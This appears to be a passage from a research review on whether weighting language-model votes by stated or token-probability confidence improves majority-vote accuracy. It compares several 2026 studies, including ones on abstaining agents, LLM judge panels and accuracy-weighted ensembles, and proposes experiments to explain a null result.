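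The remaining errors come from a bias that all the samples share. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, a thousand samples will estimate that rate more precisely than ten would, and the majority will be wrong almost every time. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a user can't tell a unanimously right panel from a unanimously wrong one, and that correlated errors can make unanimously wrong panels more common than they would be if errors were independent.

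### Agents that abstain when unsure

Confidence can also determine who votes instead of how much each vote counts. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proves a version of the jury theorem for agents that abstain when they doubt their own ability. Each agent has a fixed chance of answering correctly but doesn't know what that chance is. It answers a series of two-option practice questions and learns after each whether it was right. Before the final question, it calculates the probability that its accuracy exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and votes only if that probability is above a threshold.

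In Karge's simulations, half the agents were right 75% of the time and the other half 35% of the time, and each agent had 19 practice questions. With a threshold of 50%, an agent that starts with no opinion about its own ability votes if it got at least ten of the 19 right. About 99% of the stronger agents and 9% of the weaker ones would pass. Average accuracy would be 72% among those who vote, compared with 55% for the whole group. For a group of 50, abstention would raise the chance of a correct majority from roughly 73% to 99%. But if the threshold is too high, the stronger agents also stop voting and the group does worse.

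Karge calls it collective hallucination when the group accepts an invalid claim, and proves an upper limit on the chance of this. Suppose agent i has accuracy pᵢ and votes with probability qᵢ, and there are T rounds including the final one. Then the chance is at most

exp(−[Σ(2pᵢ − 1)qᵢ]² / (2Σ[(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4])).

The sum in the numerator is the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones. The limit applies when that lead is positive, and it falls as the lead grows. For the group of 50, the limit on the chance of hallucination is 83%, although the actual chance is about 1%. The limit is so loose because it has to cover the worst case.

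Karge also proves that the group's chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows, if average accuracy is above one half by a fixed margin and competent agents don't become ever less likely to vote. The detailed proof assumes that every agent has the same starting beliefs and threshold, and the result can fail without that assumption. Suppose half the agents are right 75% of the time but are so cautious that only 10% of them vote, while the other half are right 35% of the time and always vote. Average accuracy is 55%, but out of 100 agents, about 21 would vote for the right answer and 34 for the wrong one. A larger group would make the wrong result more certain.

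Karge's agents also differ from language models that state their confidence. The agents learn from feedback about their general accuracy, while a language model usually states its confidence in a particular answer without such feedback. An agent with a good record in astronomy would still vote on which planet is hottest, even if it wrongly believed the answer was Mercury. The theorem assumes that agents make errors independently, which rules out a misconception that most of them share. Karge leaves correlated errors and tests with language models to future work.

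## Trials of confidence-weighted voting with language models

In trials with language models, weighting votes by confidence has produced anything from a small loss to a gain of about five percentage points. The largest gain comes from one of the weakest comparisons. In the best-controlled trial, verbalized confidence helped only a little.

### Repeated answers from one model

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on about 17,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each question, they sampled 30 answers with written reasoning. They then had the model rate each finished answer, so the plain and weighted votes used the same answers. To estimate how well a vote of five or ten answers works, they drew 500 random sets of that size from the 30 and averaged the results.

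Taubenfeld and colleagues give an answer with confidence c a weight proportional to exp(c/T) rather than to c itself, where T controls how much differences in confidence matter. Suppose a model answers A twice, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, and B once, with 0.9. A wins with 59% of the total weight if T is 1, but B wins with 74% if T is 0.2. The researchers chose T for each model and confidence measure using a tenth of the data, so the method needs some questions with known answers.

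| Confidence measure | Relative accuracy gain, 5 answers | Relative accuracy gain, 10 answers | Unweighted answers needed to match 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Token probability of the whole response | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

If a plain vote is right on 70% of questions, a relative gain of 0.4% raises that to about 70.3%. The savings in the last column look much larger because each extra answer improves a plain vote only slightly, so a plain vote needs several more answers to match even a small gain.

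The four measures rank in the same order as they do for within-question discrimination. The exponential weights also helped, since ten answers weighted by verbalized confidence matched 14.4 unweighted answers with them and only 12.5 with the raw scores as weights.

Human reviewers found signs of poor quality more often in the reasoning behind answers that the model had rated low. The ratings may therefore partly reflect visible flaws in the reasoning, which could distinguish a right answer from a more popular wrong one.

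Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain in a much smaller trial, reported in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They sampled 16 replies per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on eight tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy to 75.3% when the model chose one of three labels, worth three, two or one votes, and to 78.3% when it gave a score from 0 to 10. The model gave the same label most of the time, so the labels could change few results.

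The plain majority vote used replies to a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain may come from the change of prompt. In the main part of the study, removing the confidence question didn't change accuracy, but that test used other models. A plain vote on the replies that came with scores would show how much of the gain comes from the weighting. Zhang and colleagues describe the trial only as an illustration.

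### Training confidence for use in a vote

Weighting might work better if training made a model's confidence more informative. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, including one that rewards right answers and penalizes the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome.

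Their own method doesn't use verbalized confidence. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, make it answer immediately four times at each, and record how many of those answers are right. They then train a probe on the model's activations to predict this success rate. The model gets a bonus when the probe's average confidence is higher at points where at least half the answers were right than at the other points. For example, if the probe averages 0.75 at the first group of points and 0.40 at the second, the difference is 0.35. With the weight they used, this adds 0.035 to the reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

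The evaluations compared plain and weighted votes mainly on competition mathematics, with 32 answers sampled per problem on AIME and four on the other test sets.

| What training rewarded | Confidence used as weight | Single answer | Plain majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Probe | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Right answers and matching stated confidence | Verbalized | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
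| Right answers and a margin in the probe's confidence | Probe | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |

Weighting votes by verbalized confidence did slightly worse than a plain majority vote, even though the model had been trained to match its confidence to correctness. Weighting by the probe gained 1.5 points after margin training. Both changes are small compared with the gain of about ten points from plain voting. The probe also needs access to the model's activations and training questions with known answers, so its success is weak evidence that asking a model how sure it is would help.

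Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the model stating only a few distinct confidence values. In the distribution they plot, its mean stated confidence is 0.23 and the median is 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with their calibration results, in which the same model is overconfident on all five mathematics sets. Adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives a mean confidence of 0.68 to 0.95 across the sets. The plot may cover different questions or parts of the reasoning, but it can't explain the voting result until the discrepancy is resolved.

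### A small model's judgment of its own answers

P(True) was the most useful measure for Taubenfeld and colleagues, but it can do no better than chance. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled 128 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. They split each question's answers into 16 groups of eight and took the most common answer in each group. P(True) predicted whether a group's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. The quarter of groups with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups.

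They suggest that the model's small size, its training and the high randomness of the sampling caused this result. The result also depends on how they computed the score, because averaging P(True) over a group's eight answers raised the AUROC to 0.61. Both figures pool answers to different questions, so they don't show whether P(True) separates right from wrong answers to the same question. The study doesn't report a vote weighted by P(True) alone, so it gives reason to doubt the measure but doesn't show that weighting votes by it fails.

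A score based on agreement among the eight answers in a group was much better at predicting whether the group was right, with an AUROC of 0.70. Sakai and colleagues used this score in a voting system where a group keeps more of its vote when its answers agree more closely. The rest goes to groups with similar written reasoning, which may pass it on again, until every vote has settled on an answer. Accuracy rose to 42.2%, from 40.7% with a plain majority vote of the groups. The system corrected a wrong majority on 366 questions and overturned a right one on 185.

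They derive a condition for when a minority wins. Suppose k groups favor answer A, m favor B, and n = k + m. If all groups on the same side behave alike, B wins when

n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m.

Here r is the share of its vote that a group passes on divided by the share it keeps, and λ is the fraction of the passed-on share that crosses to the other side. On one philosophy question, ten groups gave a wrong answer and six gave the right one. The ten groups kept 28.7% of their votes and sent 53.4% of the rest to the other side, while the six kept 32.7% and sent 48.1% of the rest across. The left side of the condition is about 5.4, which exceeds the majority's lead of 4, so the minority won.

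This condition weights answers by agreement, regardless of which answer is right, so it can favor a mistake that a model makes consistently. On one engineering question, seven groups gave the right answer and seven gave the same wrong one. The system chose the wrong answer because the answers within the wrong groups agreed more.

### Panels of judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two responses is better. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is correct and the other has a subtle error. Each judge chose a response and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

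A plain majority vote of the judges was right on 80.0% of pairs, and so was a confidence-weighted vote. The plain majority already used confidence to break ties, which may have reduced the difference between them. A third rule, which gave extra weight to confidence near 100, was right on 81.7%. That is six more pairs, which is too few to rule out chance unless the two rules agreed on nearly all the other pairs.

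The judges' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of pairs, the lowest score of any judge, but stated confidence above 90 on nearly every pair. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 77%, with an average confidence of at most 89. Weighting votes by confidence therefore gave the worst judge slightly more influence than one of the best. Mistral-Nemo's score is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring may have counted some replies as wrong for other reasons, such as an unreadable format.

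### When models see one another's confidence

In a debate, models read each other's answers and can change their own. If they also see confidence figures, the rest could adopt a mistake that many of them state confidently. The voting trials don't test this, because each model or sample answers separately.

The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Tian and colleagues. They gave one model the judges' verdicts, stated confidence and explanations, and asked it for a final decision. They told it to note the confidence scores but focus on the quality of the explanations. Of the 12 models they tried in this role, four did better than the plain majority vote, one did equally well and seven did worse.

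The majority had been wrong on 70 of the 350 pairs. These three models treated its verdicts very differently:

| Model making the final decision | Wrong majorities corrected (of 70) | Right majorities overturned (of 280) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 12 | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 17 | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 112 | 49.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 mostly followed the majority. This helped it greatly, since its accuracy was only 49.7% when it judged alone, but it also accepted 57 of the 70 errors the others shared. Qwen3 corrected nearly half of those errors, so a model that reads a confident majority's arguments doesn't always accept its verdict. GPT-4o kept most of the majority's errors but also overturned 40% of its correct verdicts, so conformity alone doesn't explain its failure.

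The judges decided once, without debate, and never revised their verdicts. The experiment also had no version without confidence scores, so it can't show what difference the scores made. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pitre and colleagues as evidence that models in a debate can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure. That fits the concern, but it doesn't show that stated confidence causes the convergence. A direct test would run the same debates with and without confidence scores, using questions where the initial majority is wrong, and track the share of models giving the wrong answer after each round.

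### Weights based on accuracy and agreement between models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, don't use confidence at all. They weight each model by its accuracy over a whole set of questions. If a model has accuracy x on questions with K options, its weight is

log((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

This is the log-odds rule for voters of known accuracy when there are two options. The weight is larger when there are more options because independent voters rarely choose the same wrong one by chance.

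The difficulty is to find x without an answer key. If two models make independent errors on questions with two options, the chance that they agree is

x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

With three models, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. For example, if the three pairs of models agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, and every model beats chance, then the models must be 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

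Shared mistakes can make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time but agree with each other on 90% of questions because they make the same errors. The equations then give the good model an accuracy of 59% and the other two 95%, so the vote would give the shared mistakes more weight than the better model's answers. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to some kinds of correlated errors, and their methods still beat a plain majority vote on panels of four models, two from each of two families.

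#### Reversing the surprisingly popular rule

Ai and colleagues also adapted the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer whose actual vote most exceeds its expected vote. They calculated the expected vote from how often each model gives an answer when another model gives a particular answer, rather than asking the models to predict the vote. Their inverse version calculates the expected vote as if each model had given a different answer from the one it gave.

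They illustrate the difference with two models that are always right and two that guess between two options. Suppose the reliable models say A and the guessers both say B. Each reliable model's answer predicts that the other will agree, so the expected vote for A is 2.33. A gets only 2 votes, so the original rule wrongly picks B. If each model had given the opposite answer, the expected vote for A would be 1.67. The 2 actual votes exceed that, so the inverse rule picks A.

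With two options, the inverse rule in effect adds the original expected vote to the actual vote, while the original rule subtracts it. The inverse rule therefore rewards agreement between models that usually agree, instead of rewarding surprise. This works when models agree because they are accurate, but would fail when they agree because they make the same mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested panels of four models on three kinds of questions. UltraFeedback asks which of two responses is better, MMLU is a large set of exam questions with four options, and ARMMAN asks whether a woman in India will listen to her next maternal health message. These are the results for the panel of four strong models:

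| Question set | Plain majority | Surprisingly popular | Inverse rule | Estimated-accuracy weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a plain majority are small but unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, the accuracy weights corrected the majority on 1,821 questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 659. GPT-4o alone did better on that set than any voting method, but a user couldn't know this in advance without an answer key or some other reason to trust GPT-4o most.

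#### Better tie-breaking

Ai and colleagues suggest that the original rule does poorly because language models lack the systematic biases that it corrects in human crowds. The number of voters also matters. With four models, two options and no preference for either position, the original and inverse rules both follow every 3–1 majority. They differ from a plain vote only in ties, where they pick opposite answers. A plain vote that breaks ties at random should therefore score halfway between them. In a simulation with four models of different accuracy, the plain vote scored 85.1%, close to the midpoint between the original rule's 79.9% and the inverse rule's 90.5%.

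On such questions, the inverse rule has an advantage because it breaks ties in favor of the more reliable models, but it can't correct a 3–1 mistake. The real results fit this analysis less well, since the original rule beat a plain majority in 15 of 16 panels on UltraFeedback. Some of the weaker models tended to choose the option in one position, which could make the calculation inaccurate. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the option labeled A on 76% of ARMMAN questions.

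Ties also explain most of the gain on questions with a shared mistake. Ai and colleagues collected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. Plain voting was right on 17.2% of them, the inverse rule on 18.7% and the accuracy weights on 24.8%. The right answer can have at most two of the four votes on these questions, so plain voting can be right only by winning a tie. The accuracy weights help when two better models are right and two worse ones share the mistake. If only one model is right, it would need more weight than at least two others combined to win the vote.

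### Explaining the null result

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain from weighting votes by confidence. The table compares their result with the trials that measured the effect of weighting:

| Voters | Source of confidence | Votes per question | Change from plain majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, each polled alone | Verbalized, 0 to 100 | 10 | +0.4% (relative) |
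| Nine open models, each polled alone | P(True) | 10 | +1.1% (relative) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Verbalized, 0 to 10 | 16 | +5.2 points |
| Reasoning model trained to match confidence to correctness | Verbalized | 4 or 32 | −0.8 points |
| Reasoning model trained with a margin reward | Probe | 4 or 32 | +1.5 points |
| Panel of judges | Verbalized, 0 to 100 | 1 per model | None |
| Five open models in the null study, each polled alone | Verbalized, 0 to 100 | 25 | −3.3 to +0.4 points, depending on the question set |

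#### Sample size

Much of the conflict disappears when the effects are put on the same scale. In the trial by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the average gain from verbalized confidence was about 0.3 percentage points. In the null study, the average change was +0.2 points on BoolQ and +0.4 on the forecasting questions. The null study was too small to reliably detect even a three-point gain, so it could easily have missed a gain of 0.3 points.

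The number of answers per question may matter too. The gain from verbalized confidence fell from 0.8% with five answers to 0.4% with ten. It may be smaller still with the 25 answers in the null study, but the published averages stop at ten.

#### Verbalized or token-probability confidence

The source of the confidence scores also appears to be part of the explanation. When Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted the same answers by different confidence measures, P(True) improved accuracy nearly three times as much as verbalized confidence did. The study with the null result used only verbalized confidence, so a smaller effect was to be expected.

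But token probabilities aren't always better. P(True) had an AUROC below chance in Qwen3-1.7B, and the probability of the whole response saved about as many samples as verbalized confidence did. The two kinds of confidence also carry different information. Over 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between verbalized confidence and the probability of the chosen answer.

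#### One model or several

The number of models can't explain the conflict, because the detailed results on both sides come from polling one model at a time. It may explain why confidence didn't help the panel of judges, since weighting models that use different confidence scales can favor whichever one tends to give high numbers. Samples from a single model at least share the same tendencies in how they express confidence. This is conjecture, because no trial here compares repeated samples with a panel on the same questions using the same confidence measure.

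#### Trained or untrained confidence

Training can't explain the conflict either, since neither study trained its models to produce better confidence scores. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that training helps when it improves the ranking of answers to the same question. But the versions they compared differ in both the training reward and the source of confidence, so the loss with verbalized confidence can't be attributed to either one alone.

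#### Reasoning tasks or factual questions

Weighting may help more on reasoning tasks because a model can reread its working and find a mistake, while a one-word answer to a factual question leaves it nothing to check. The reviews of the models' reasoning fit this idea but don't test it. The GPT-4.1 nano trial counts somewhat against it, because it found a gain on classification tasks that included two-option questions, but the change of prompt makes that gain uncertain.

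The comparisons also differ in whether the plain and weighted votes were counted from the same answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues used the same answers for both, while the study with the null result apparently used answers to different prompts. Differences between the prompts could have hidden a small gain from weighting or created a small loss.

An experiment could test the role of the task by asking one model the same questions with and without written reasoning, then requesting its confidence after each finished answer. It should include many factual questions on which the most common answer is wrong. If confidence weighting helped only when the model had written out its reasoning, that would support the difference in tasks as an explanation. If weighting helped equally in both conditions, sample size and the source of confidence would be better explanations.
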